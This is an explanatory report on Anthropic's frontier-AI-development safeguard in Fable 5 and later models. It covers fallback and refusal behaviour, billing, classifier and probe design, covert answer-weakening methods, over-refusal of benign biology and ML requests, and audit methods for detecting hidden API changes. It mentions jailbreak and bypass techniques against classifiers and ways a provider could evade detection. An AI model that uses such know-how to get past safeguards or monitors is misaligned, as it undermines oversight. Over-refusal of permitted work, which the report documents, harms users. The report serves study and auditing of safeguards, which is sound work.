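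What a user sees now depends on how they reach the model. In Anthropic's web, desktop and mobile apps, Claude reruns the flagged request on an Opus model, displays a notice about the switch and labels the answer with the model that wrote it. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back. The safeguard may then trigger again because the flagged request is still part of the conversation. If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and they can edit the message or send it to a weaker model themselves.

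The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory. A person can therefore trigger a fallback with material they did not write, such as a web page that Claude found while answering an unrelated question.

When the classifier flags a request sent through Anthropic's programming interface (API), the software gets a refusal by default. According to the June version of Anthropic's developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, the response counts as successful, but its stop reason is "refusal" and its category is "frontier_llm". If the classifier acts before the model has written anything, the answer is empty, so a program that doesn't check the stop reason may treat the refusal as a blank reply. Anthropic defines the category as requests that could help develop competing AI models, and warns that harmless machine-learning work can also trigger it.

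Developers can ask the API to retry a refused request on up to three other models. The response then names the model that answered. For about an hour afterwards, the API may send later turns of the conversation to that model without trying Fable 5 again. This avoids paying for a refusal on every turn, but a single false positive can move the rest of a long task to a weaker model. A count of flagged requests would therefore understate how much work the safeguard affects.

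Customers had little time to try the new behaviour in June, because the US order that Bike4Mind recorded cut off access two days after Anthropic announced the change. The order concerned a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, which Anthropic had described in the system card as extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break. The timing has led some people to connect the order with the limits on AI research, but Anthropic had already promised to make the research safeguard visible, so the order cannot have caused the reversal. Anthropic later restored access.

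In June, Anthropic did not charge for a refusal that arrived before the model had written anything. By late November, it charged for these refusals in three categories, including frontier-model development, according to the later version of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. The company says this disrupts people who try to get around its safeguards at scale, but the charge also applies to requests refused by mistake. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), a refusal costs $1 when a coding agent sends 100,000 tokens of files and notes, before any discount for repeated text. If another model then answers, Anthropic charges for that too.

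Anthropic justified its choice of categories by the classifier's accuracy in them. In the developer guide it wrote that it measured "low volumes" of false positives in these areas as of September, and on the help page it wrote that its false positive rates were lowest there. A category with few requests will have few false positives even if the classifier often gets them wrong, and the lowest of several rates can still be high. Anthropic published no figures for the volumes or the rates.

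### The safeguard on later models

Anthropic has released several models since June, and it has not treated them alike.

| Model | Release in 2026 | Frontier-development safeguard | What happens to a flagged request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, first version | 9 June | Hidden | Fable 5 gives a weakened answer |
| Fable 5, revised | Change announced 10 June | Visible | An Opus model answers in the apps; the API refuses by default |
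| Opus 5 | 24 July | None | Not applicable |
| Fable 5.1 | 1 September | Visible | Same as revised Fable 5 |
| Opus 5.5 | After 1 September | Visible | Opus 5 answers in the apps; the API refuses by default |
| Fable 5.2 | November | Not documented | Not documented |

Opus 5 is the hardest case to reconcile with Anthropic's reasons. In its system card, Anthropic judged the model's ability to do AI research and development comparable to that of Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 without the safeguards. Yet Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* states that Opus 5 does not fall back to another model on questions about frontier language models. Since July, customers have been able to take a training-software request that Fable 5 turned away to Opus 5, which Anthropic considers about as good at this kind of work. The Opus 5 card also says that the model's safeguards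 match those of Fable 5, but that sentence refers to cybersecurity.

Anthropic's developer guide says the company sets safeguards for each model and area according to the model's capability. This would explain the difference if Opus 5 were clearly weaker at AI research, but Anthropic did not describe it that way. The company judged Fable 5 more capable overall, and it may have been unwilling to add a new source of false positives to Opus 5, a more widely used product. The documents do not establish the reason for the difference.

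The safeguard continued on Fable 5.1, but a reader could easily miss this. The June system card for Fable 5 had a section headed "Novel safeguards". The September card has no such heading in its contents, and in the summary and introduction Anthropic names biology and cybersecurity as the restricted areas without mentioning AI development. Anthropic describes the safeguard on the help page, which covers both Fable models.

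The help page also keeps distributed training infrastructure and chip design from the June list of examples but replaces pretraining pipelines with "kernel development for certain non-standard chips". A kernel is a small program that carries out one of a model's basic calculations, such as multiplying large tables of numbers, as fast as a particular chip allows. Anthropic does not say which chips count as non-standard. The new example fits the national-security reason that Anthropic's spokesperson gave in June, since foreign laboratories cut off from the leading American chips need this kind of software for their own chips. Pretraining pipelines may still be restricted, because both lists are only examples.

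For Opus 5.5, Anthropic again gives kernel development as its example and calls the restricted set of capabilities small. Its own tests suggest that the classifier also stops people who are not building competitors. On the model's product page, Anthropic explains that it ran the benchmarks with the safeguards on, that Opus 5 completed the frontier-development tasks on which the safeguards intervened, and that these interventions probably lowered the scores. Benchmark tasks are exercises, though some closely resemble the work Anthropic wants to restrict.

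Anthropic runs verification programmes that loosen the cybersecurity and biology safeguards for approved organisations, but its help pages describe no equivalent for AI research. They direct users with legitimate work to a feedback button. In June, the vetted partners with access to Mythos 5 were not subject to any of the Fable 5 classifiers, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, but Anthropic had chosen them for their work on defending software.

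There is little public information on Fable 5.2, and the documents reviewed here do not confirm that it has the safeguard. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, presents it as the company's most capable model for technical work. The help page on fallbacks covers only Fable 5 and 5.1. The late-November developer guide does not list Fable 5.2 among the models whose classifiers can refuse a request, though the guide may have lagged behind the release. Anthropic kept the safeguard on the previous Fable model and extended it to Opus 5.5, so it would be surprising if the company had dropped it from a stronger model.

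## How does a safeguard tell frontier development from ordinary machine-learning work?

Anthropic's frontier-development safeguard depends on a classifier that must judge, mostly from the text of a conversation, whether the work would help someone build a leading model. Anthropic has not published this classifier's design, but it has published detailed papers on its classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which it used as the model for its cybersecurity classifiers. The frontier-development classifier probably works similarly, but its error rates could be very different, because a weapons request is easier to recognise than a rival's request for help with training code.

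### How a classifier screens a conversation

Anthropic's researchers start with a set of rules, called a constitution, describing which content to allow and which to restrict. They use the rules to generate artificial conversations and train the classifier on them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the first paper on the method, used one classifier to check the user's request and another to check the model's answer. The pair raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations, or about 19 more refusals, and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

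The answer classifier never saw the request, and an answer full of code words can look harmless without it. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore tried an "exchange classifier", which checks the answer together with the request while the model is still writing. When they invited people to try to break the system, this design roughly halved the rate of serious failures but needed 50% more compute than the earlier pair of classifiers.

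They cut the cost by screening in two stages:

1. A probe scores every exchange. A probe is a simple formula that takes the numbers the main model produces internally as it writes, multiplies them by learned weights and converts the sum into a score. The main model has already done nearly all the computing, so the probe is almost free. For one mid-sized open model, the researchers estimated 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The system averages the score over recent tokens so that a single alarming word does not trigger it.
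2. If the score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a small language model trained as a classifier. It then combines the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe and 45% on the classifier, and blocks the exchange if the result is too high.

The threshold for the first stage can be low because users don't notice when an exchange goes on to the second stage. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system scored conversations without blocking them. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05%, which is fewer than one in a hundred of the exchanges that reached that stage. The system used about a fortieth of the computing that the exchange classifier uses on its own, and testers found only one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts.

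All these results concern weapons-related content, and even there accuracy remains uncertain. The 0.05% figure is the share of all traffic that was flagged, whether correctly or mistakenly. When used alone, the probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. This problem could be worse in AI research, where permitted and restricted work share most of their vocabulary.

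### What happens on a flag

This kind of classifier checks an answer as the model writes it, so it can flag the answer before it is finished. If the customer's software receives the text piece by piece and the developer has turned on fallback, the replacement model continues from the visible text that the first model had written, according to Anthropic's developer guide. It does not get the first model's reasoning. If the software waits for the complete answer, the replacement model starts again from the beginning.

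A flag matters more in a long task than in a short chat. When Anthropic ran Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 programming tasks, a safeguard moved the rest of the task to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of attempts. Anthropic reported that Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88.0% for Mythos 5, which has the same weights, and 82.7% for Opus 4.8. It did not report which classifiers intervened, so the 20.9% doesn't measure the frontier-development safeguard. But at launch Anthropic gave an upper limit of 5% for ordinary sessions, and 20.9% is more than four times that. The rate in technical work can therefore be much higher than the average over all users.

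### Three ways to weaken an answer without replacing the model

The three methods Anthropic named for the first, hidden version of the safeguard are all standard techniques, but they act at different points in the model.

Prompt modification is the simplest method. The model reads its instructions and the conversation as one long text, so it treats an inserted line like any other instruction. The line might tell it to give only general advice and leave out details that affect performance. Engineers can write or change such a line in minutes. But the model may mention the instruction in its answer, and a persistent user may get it to help anyway because it still has the knowledge.

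A steering vector changes a model's internal state, the list of thousands of numbers that represents each token at each step of the calculation. To build one, engineers can run the model on two sets of prompts that differ in one quality, such as expert and careless engineering, then average the internal numbers for each set and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction, *v*, that roughly corresponds to the quality. When a request is flagged, the system changes the internal state *h* to *h* + *αv*, where *α* sets the strength and its sign sets whether the answers get better or worse. A probe measures how far *h* already points in a given direction, without changing it.

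Choosing *α* is the hard part, because a value that is too small barely changes the answer and one that is too large makes the model write nonsense. The direction also rarely isolates a single quality, so steering along it can damage abilities the engineers wanted to keep. Anthropic did not say which method caused the repeated reasoning failures in its early prototypes, but excessive steering could have that effect.

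Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's weights, so the developer would need to run a second full copy of the model for flagged requests. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning avoids this. In a common form, low-rank adaptation, engineers leave the original weights unchanged and add the product of two narrow tables to a large table of weights. A 4,096 by 4,096 table has about 16.8 million weights, while two 4,096 by 8 tables have 65,536 in total, or 0.4% as many. Engineers could train the add-on on answers that are correct but generic and load it only for flagged requests. The result is usually more stable than steering, but engineers need examples and time to prepare it, and they have to repeat the work for each new model.

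Whichever method the developer chooses, it must still decide which requests should get weakened answers, so a hidden safeguard can misclassify requests just as a visible one can. Anthropic asks users to report requests that its classifiers block by mistake and uses these reports to narrow the classifiers, according to its help page. Users who received a deliberately weakened answer would not know they had anything to report, so the developer would lose this way of finding mistakes.

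### Why AI research is hard to sort

Separating harmful requests from benign ones is already difficult in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. The company sorts requests into clearly harmful, dual-use (useful for both good and harmful purposes) and clearly benign, and it also blocks some very likely benign requests as a safety margin. The clearly harmful requests give a biology classifier a fixed category to learn from.

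Almost no category of AI development request is clearly harmful in itself. Explaining how to split a training run across machines, for example, is not dangerous. Anthropic wants to avoid helping people build competing models, but whether a model competes with Claude depends on the user's plans, which may not appear in the code.

A student might train a small language model to learn how it works, while a university laboratory trains a larger one for a paper. A safety team might train one with a deliberate flaw to check whether its tests can find the flaw, and a rival company might train one to sell. All four need software that loads text, divides the work among chips, saves progress and recovers from crashes, and they may use the same free libraries. The biggest difference is scale, but the number of chips is often a setting in a separate file, and someone who asks for help with the main program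 may never mention the number.

Filtering by topic would not separate frontier development from ordinary machine-learning work. Cunningham and colleagues describe an OpenAI system that begins by checking whether a conversation concerns biology. That check doesn't affect most users, because they never discuss advanced biology. A similar check for machine learning would flag anyone building a spam filter or studying for an exam on the subject.

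Cybersecurity has a more useful dividing line. Fable 5.1 lets users search for vulnerabilities in source code, which programmers write, but blocks searches in compiled programs, which computers run. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't. The classifier can detect which form the user has supplied, and this is some evidence of whether the user is a defender or an attacker. Kernels for non-standard chips, which Anthropic now gives as an example of restricted AI work, may be a similar clue to who is asking, since few students or academics need them. But engineers at a small chip company need them whether or not the company is building a language model.

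The developer can also use information from outside the conversation. Anthropic uses "a range of account trust signals" to reduce mistaken flags on its Opus 5 models, but it does not say what they are. In its launch announcement for Fable 5, Anthropic said it would keep all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests and partly to find false positives. A month of requests is far better evidence of a project's size than one message. However, a classifier that blocks in real time has to act long before a month of requests has accumulated, and customers who want their work kept private may object to the records.

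Some people will try to hide what they are doing. In the weapons tests, disguising a request often made the answer worse. One such attack cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%. Someone doing frontier work may avoid this loss of quality, because ordinary engineering questions seldom state their purpose anyway.

### Four sample requests

The following requests are invented. Anthropic has not said how its classifier would treat them, so the likely results are judgments based on the examples it has given.

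A user is training a small model on one chip to label customer reviews as positive or negative, and asks why it stopped improving. Nothing about this request resembles frontier development, so flagging it would be a mistake.

A user wants a program that cleans 50 gigabytes of web text and uses it to pretrain a model with 100 million weights on eight chips. Pretraining pipelines were one of Anthropic's examples in June, but this model is thousands of times smaller than the leading ones, and a student could train it for a course. A classifier that has learned to recognise pretraining might flag the request, but one that also considers scale should allow it.

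A user pastes an error log and asks why a training job on 64 machines freezes when the machines exchange results. Neither the organisation nor the model appears in the log. It could have come from a university computing centre, a start-up, a safety team or a leading company running a small test. The request is about distributed training infrastructure, which Anthropic lists as restricted, but the text does not contain enough information to tell whether the sender is someone Anthropic wants to stop.

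A user asks for a design that keeps a frontier pretraining run going on 50,000 chips despite daily hardware failures, with custom kernels for a chip that is not yet on sale. The classifier should flag this request because it matches several of Anthropic's examples and very few organisations could use the answer. But the user might work for a chipmaker that wants to show customers what its product can do.

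Training a classifier on more examples like the first and last requests would not help much with the stalled run, because the missing information is about the sender. The only options are to ask who the user is, accept that some rivals will get help, or block some people who are not rivals.

### Why "0.03% of traffic" says little about accuracy

Anthropic estimated that its original, hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Very different classifiers could produce that figure. The table compares two hypothetical classifiers that each screen one million requests and catch 90% of those they are meant to catch.

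| Hypothetical figures | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that really are frontier development | 100 | 280 |
| Of these, correctly flagged | 90 | 252 |
| Share of all other requests wrongly flagged | 0.02% | 0.004% |
| Number wrongly flagged | about 200 | about 40 |
| Total flagged | about 290 | about 292 |
| Share of traffic flagged | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Precision | 31% | 86% |

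More than two thirds of the requests that classifier A flags are harmless, compared with about one in seven for classifier B. Classifier A wrongly flags only 0.02% of harmless requests, but there are 999,900 harmless requests and only 100 real targets. When the target is rare, even a very low error rate can produce more false alarms than correct flags.

The same problem affects Anthropic's justification for charging for these refusals, which was that false positives occur in "low volumes". Two hundred mistakes in a million requests could count as a low volume, yet under classifier A most customers charged for a refusal would have done nothing the safeguard was meant to stop. To find out which case is closer to the truth, someone would have to review a sample of flagged conversations, and for requests like the stalled training run, the reviewer would also need to know who sent them.

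Mistaken flags also add up over a long task. If each harmless request had a 0.02% chance of being flagged, an agent that made 500 requests would have about a 10% chance of being flagged at least once. In practice, most customers would never see a mistaken flag, but people who train language models for harmless reasons would see many.

How much precision a developer should give up depends on the harm a missed request could do. A single detailed answer about a weapon could contribute to a catastrophe, so blocking many harmless questions to stop one dangerous one may be worthwhile. A single answer about training software does little to speed up a rival, whose benefit comes from using the model every day. This favors a narrow classifier that misses some requests but still makes the model unreliable for a rival's work. The argument Anthropic made in June about probing weighs against this, because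 a visible classifier that misses half of all attempts might only slow a determined user down.

### False positives after launch

The best-documented mistakes involve biology, where Anthropic had deliberately blocked almost everything. A Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint said Fable 5 refused to tell a user about mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist who studies cancer, could not get an answer even to "hello". He suspected that biological material in his chat history was the cause, which is plausible because one flagged item in stored memory could affect every conversation.

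The report also mentioned users whom Fable 5 blocked from analysing its own published system information. This is the closest of these cases to AI research, but system cards discuss biological weapons and hacking at length, and the classifier may have reacted to that instead. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade the day after release and got a normal answer a day later.

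These reports show that the mistakes happened, but not how often. People post screenshots of absurd refusals and rarely of sensible ones. Mistaken refusals of AI research requests are also harder to publicize, because the user would have to convince readers that a piece of training code was harmless.

### How Anthropic has adjusted its other classifiers

Anthropic has since changed its biology and cybersecurity classifiers several times, and not always to loosen them. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July after the US government order, it had a new cybersecurity classifier that blocked the technique behind the order in more than 99% of cases, according to Poireault (2026), *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* acknowledged that the new classifier also led to more mistaken flags during routine coding and debugging. It maintained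 that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work, and that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. If so, the stricter classifier inconvenienced programmers without keeping much from attackers.

In August, Anthropic loosened the biology classifier. It rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Professional work in areas such as virology and drug design remained blocked. The company wrote that waiting for a precise classifier would have delayed Fable 5's release by weeks or months.

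Anthropic also reduced mistaken cybersecurity flags for Fable 5.1, released in September. To measure the change, it had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions in a sample of real ones, then counted how many each model's classifier blocked. Fable 5.1's classifier blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5's, but it blocked more than Opus 5's because Anthropic had kept a wider safety margin for the more capable model.

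Early testing in November showed about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Fable 5.1 had kept Fable 5's biology safeguards, so the two biology reductions can be roughly combined. If the tests covered similar traffic, biology fallbacks in November would be about 9% of their level at launch (0.15 × 0.60).

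A fall in blocks is an improvement only if the classifier still catches what it should, since a classifier that is switched off has no false positives either. Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as those of Fable 5.1. It also published a cybersecurity test of Fable 5.1 in which the classifiers flagged essentially all of a set of harmful examples. It has published neither kind of figure for frontier development.

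Anthropic could refine the frontier-development classifier in the same way, by writing more detailed exceptions and testing them on real traffic. The hard part would be labelling that traffic. A language model can often tell from a coding session whether the user is fixing a security hole or exploiting one, but a session about a stalled training run may contain nothing that shows whether the user works for a university or a competitor. A classifier trained on the model's guesses would learn the same mistakes.

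## Can outsiders detect and measure such a safeguard?

Outsiders can confirm that Anthropic's visible safeguard on frontier AI development exists and count how often it stops their own requests, but they cannot count how often it stops other people's harmless work. They would have had very little chance of measuring the hidden version. Nobody appears to have published an independent measurement of either version.

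### What an audit would have to establish

Outsiders can check some claims about the safeguard with a paid account, but checking others requires a copy of the model without the safeguard, or records that only the developer holds.

| Claim | What a paid account can show | What only the developer can provide |
|---|---|---|
| The safeguard exists | Labelled refusals, if the measure is visible; very little if it is hidden | A list of every measure that can alter a live request |
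| It covers only certain work | Which test requests trigger it | The classifier's written rules and its threshold |
| It rarely stops harmless work | The false-positive rate on harmless test requests | A random sample of real flagged conversations |
| It rarely misses its targets | The miss rate on invented frontier requests | A sample of unflagged conversations, with the senders' identities |
| It treats customers alike | Whether several accounts get the same result | The exemptions and the account signals that the classifier uses |
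| It changes only when announced | Whether the same requests get the same result each month | A dated log of changes |
| It reduces real capability | How well the fallback model does on the same tasks | The unrestricted model, for a side-by-side test |

A tester can estimate the false-positive rate by sending harmless machine-learning requests. If none of *n* requests triggers the safeguard, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that it is below 0.02%, the rate of the less precise of the two invented classifiers above, would take about 15,000 requests with no flags. The tester still wouldn't know the precision, which also depends on how many real customers are doing frontier development.

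Misses are harder to measure because the tester needs realistic frontier-development requests. The people best able to write them work for the few companies that train frontier models, and the companies' real requests are trade secrets. Experts would also disagree about what belongs in the test. For example, if the classifier lets through a chipmaker's request for custom kernels, that is a miss only if the safeguard is meant to cover chipmakers.

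A tester could check for equal treatment by sending identical requests from several accounts. Newly opened accounts would all look alike to Anthropic, so they would not show whether its account trust signals favor large or long-standing customers. Volunteers could send the same requests from their real accounts, which would reveal differences in treatment but not the reasons for them.

Thorough testers also risk suspension under Anthropic's terms, because someone who sends hundreds of requests about frontier training runs looks much like the rivals the company wants to stop. So even an audit through the public API may need Anthropic's permission.

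### What testers have measured on Fable 5

Several organisations have measured how often Fable 5's safeguards activate, mostly on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, collects results from June. The testing company Artificial Analysis recorded a fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly science questions. Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. Vals AI, another tester, reported that it refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

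Vals AI also published its scores in two versions, one with Opus 4.8 answering the refused questions and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Counting refusals as failures lowered the overall score only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but it lowered the score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 93.18% to 55.56%, which took Fable 5 from second place to 94th. An average over many kinds of work can therefore hide a safeguard that greatly lowers the model's score in one field.

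Testers could make these calculations only because they could see the refusals. According to *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026), Fable 5 at first appeared to score 10 to 15 percentage points below its predecessors on two medical benchmarks. With the refused questions excluded, it matched or beat every other model tested. If Anthropic had silently weakened the answers instead, the same data would have suggested that Fable 5 knew less medicine than its predecessors.

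Even visible fallbacks are easy to overlook. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, recorded the switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry, so testers had to search the logs to see which model had done the work. Kilo, a coding-tool vendor, reran its own benchmark in July and found that Opus had handled 861 of 5,408 steps, or 16%. In 53 sessions, Fable 5 did none of the work. Kilo warned that its debugging and code-review tasks resemble the cybersecurity work that Anthropic restricts, so most customers would probably see a lower rate.

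None of these testers measured the frontier-development safeguard separately. The only outside evidence is anecdotal. A reader commenting on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay about the June measure, described being switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper. The reader thought the work was good and would not have noticed the switch without the notification. The comment does not show which classifier caused the switch.

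Outsiders could measure the visible version of the safeguard fairly easily, because the API marks these refusals with their own category. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible design. It uses 141 biology prompts in 47 groups of three, keeping the task the same within each group and changing only the level of risk. In a version for AI development, each group could ask for the same help with a stalled training job and change only the number of chips. The results would show whether the number of chips affects refusals and roughly how many trigger one. They would not show how the classifier handles real customers' requests, which are messier and come with long histories.

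### Testing the case for a hidden safeguard

Anthropic argued in June that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, while a hidden one can be narrower. It soon dropped the hidden version, but another developer could still use the argument.

Automated attacks exploit visible refusals. The essay on silent safeguards gives the example of boundary-point jailbreaking, a method from the UK AI Security Institute that defeated Anthropic's weapons classifiers using only information about which prompts they flagged. An attacker facing a hidden safeguard sees an answer that may or may not be slightly worse, and it can take hundreds of attempts to be sure, as calculated below.

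That makes Anthropic's claim about robustness plausible. Its claim that hiding the measure kept false positives very low is harder to accept. A classifier can be narrower if it does not have to catch every rewording, but only Anthropic could count the false positives. The essay adds that the company could have widened a hidden safeguard over time without anyone noticing. Users might have seen the model get worse at some tasks, but they could not have known whether the cause was a wider safeguard or an ordinary decline in quality.

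It is also unclear how well secrecy would have worked against a rival laboratory, which has the staff and computing power to run large tests. One commenter on the essay thought that Chinese developers would need only a few hours to recognise the weakened answers. Another doubted this, because a laboratory that had never seen Fable 5 at full strength would have nothing to compare them with. Neither offered evidence. A rival with good engineers would probably notice quickly if training code written by Fable 5 ran slowly, but it might conclude that the model was not very good at writing such code.

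Students and academics are less likely to find out, so secrecy probably harms them more. In the day after the launch, the essay's author spoke to many friends in AI safety research, almost none of whom could tell whether their work would trigger the measure. They were very reluctant to use Fable 5. Anthropic expected the measure to affect 0.03% of traffic, but it could discourage a much larger group from using the model.

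Hidden weakening would also distort research on how much AI speeds up AI development. Outside researchers estimate this by giving models tasks such as building training software. If a safeguard silently weakened the model on those tasks, its scores would fall and the researchers would underestimate its ability to automate AI research. Policymakers who relied on those results would then underestimate the danger that Anthropic gave as its reason for the safeguard. Hidden weakening would also distort attempts to replicate published results, since a second team might trigger the safeguard where the first did not.

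Visible safeguards also complicate benchmarks, but testers can at least report scores with and without the flagged tasks. In its guidance on outside evaluations, OpenAI recommends that evaluators state which claim they are testing, such as whether a model has a capability or how well a safeguard resists attack. If a safeguard silently weakens the model, an evaluator trying to measure its capability would also be testing the safeguard without knowing it.

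### Detecting unannounced changes behind an API

Researchers have built several tests for unannounced changes by a provider. Most are meant to catch companies that resell access to one model but secretly serve a cheaper one.

One approach compares output distributions, meaning the range of answers a model gives and how often it gives each. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses answers to the same prompts from a trusted copy of a model and from the service under test. It measures the similarity of two answers by how often they have the same token in the same position. The distance between the two sources is the average similarity within the first set of answers, plus the average within the second, minus twice the average across the sets. If the sources are identical, the distance should be close to zero.

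With about 10 answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts, the test typically caught about three in four real changes (median power 77.4%) and had a false-alarm rate of 5%. It found that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in 2024 differed from the weights Meta had released.

That test works best when every answer comes from the altered model. *API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) addresses the harder case, in which a provider swaps only some answers. The test uses the claimed model's weights to score how unlikely each answer would be if that model had written it. Honest providers also change settings, but this tends to shift all the scores together, so the test corrects for a common shift and then counts the answers that remain very unlikely. With 200 requests, 10% of them swapped, it detected the main substitutes between 33% and 100% of the time, depending on the model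 and the style of request. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% across 26 honest services. Two older tests, including an adapted version of the one by Gao and colleagues, never detected the swap under the same conditions. API-TAIL failed completely in one setting, where the substitute was the previous version of the same model.

A weakened Fable 5 would probably resemble the original more closely than an earlier version does. Outsiders also cannot run this test on Fable 5, because Anthropic has not released its weights.

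Other tests need only text. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, ask a service for random numbers and short random strings, because each model's random choices are slightly biased in their own way. When a provider replaced 30% of answers with another model's, the audit detected it 85% of the time on average for pairs of models different enough to tell apart, and raised false alarms in 1.7% of cases. *KBF* (2026) uses questions at the edge of what a model knows. It caught all 155 substitutions the researchers tried across 16 services and raised no false alarms in 16 checks of unchanged services.

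Both methods treat the developer's own service as the trusted reference. This works well against a dishonest reseller, but not when the developer makes the change itself. An outsider can then compare the service only with its own past behaviour, and Anthropic's hidden safeguard was there from the first day, so there was no earlier behaviour to compare.

#### Tracking token probabilities

A model chooses each token from a list of candidates, and some APIs return the most likely candidates with their probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, used these probabilities as a cheap way to detect changes to a model. They sent a model the letter "x" every hour and recorded the probabilities for the first token of its response. These vary slightly even when the model hasn't changed, so the test compares averages over many requests.

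In laboratory tests on 290 altered versions of five open models, the method scored 0.915 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. It would cost about 14 cents a year per service at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compared with $146 for a test of whole answers. The researchers then followed 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. When they asked four providers about some of these changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details. Outsiders can therefore detect that a service has changed without learning what changed.

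Access to these probabilities is also disappearing. According to *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026), measurements of this kind on frontier models now depend on a single provider. Some services openly refuse requests for the probabilities, while others omit them without saying so.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) describe a method that doesn't need them in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. When temperature, the setting that controls randomness, is at its lowest, a model usually gives the same first word every time. On some prompts, though, two words are almost tied, and even a tiny change to the model can break the tie. The researchers search for such prompts, record how often each word appears, and check again later by asking five prompts three times each. The method scored 0.9 on the same kind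 of scale, for about $2.20 a year. They found suitable prompts for up to 78% of 131 services. In an earlier round, they watched 53 services for 23 days and found eight lasting changes, one of which matched the provider's public notice that it had replaced the model.

These alarms would almost certainly have missed Anthropic's hidden safeguard, because they use prompts such as a single letter, which would not trigger a classifier looking for work on frontier models. The probability-tracking study also found that changes made with low-rank adaptation, which Anthropic may have used to weaken answers, were hard for every method to detect. A provider that wanted to avoid detection could also recognise standard test prompts and answer them normally, so the KBF researchers generate new questions that resemble ordinary requests.

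Ordinary use doesn't reliably reveal such a safeguard either. In 2025, infrastructure bugs degraded Claude's answers for weeks before they were detected, even though at the peak they affected 16% of requests to one model. The hidden safeguard's estimated share of traffic was about 500 times smaller than that peak.

### How many trials a benchmark needs

The most direct way to detect weakening is to give the model a set of tasks and see whether it succeeds less often. This measures what users care about, but it needs many attempts. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a safeguard has cut the success rate on some kind of task from 60% to 50%. The usual formula for the number of attempts in each group is:

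*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the auditor an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. With success rates of 0.6 and 0.5, the auditor needs about 385 attempts with the safeguard and 385 without it.

If only a tenth of the test tasks trigger the safeguard, the success rate on those tasks still falls by ten points, but the average over all tasks falls by only one, from 60% to 59%. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, the auditor needs about 38,000 attempts in each group. If only 0.03% of the tasks triggered the safeguard, the share Anthropic estimated for its whole traffic, the auditor would need about four billion attempts in each group.

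The cost depends on the length of the tasks. Interconnects gives Fable 5's launch prices as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. An attempt that used 100,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens would cost $1.50 before discounts. At that rate, the smaller study, with 770 attempts, would cost about $1,200, and the larger, with 76,000, about $114,000. A well-funded laboratory could afford either, but a university group could probably afford only the smaller one.

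Choosing the right tasks therefore matters more than running many of them. An auditor who used only requests close to Anthropic's published examples would need about 385 attempts per group if every request triggered the measure, and about 1,500 if half did. Such a narrow test could confirm a suspicion, but it would not reveal a hidden safeguard in a field that nobody had thought to check.

Real benchmarks also contain fewer independent tests than they seem to. Running the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench five times produces 445 attempts, but a task that is too hard for the model the first time will usually be too hard the other four times. The result is therefore better evidence about those 89 tasks than about programming in general. Testing both groups on the same tasks helps, because differences in difficulty then largely cancel out.

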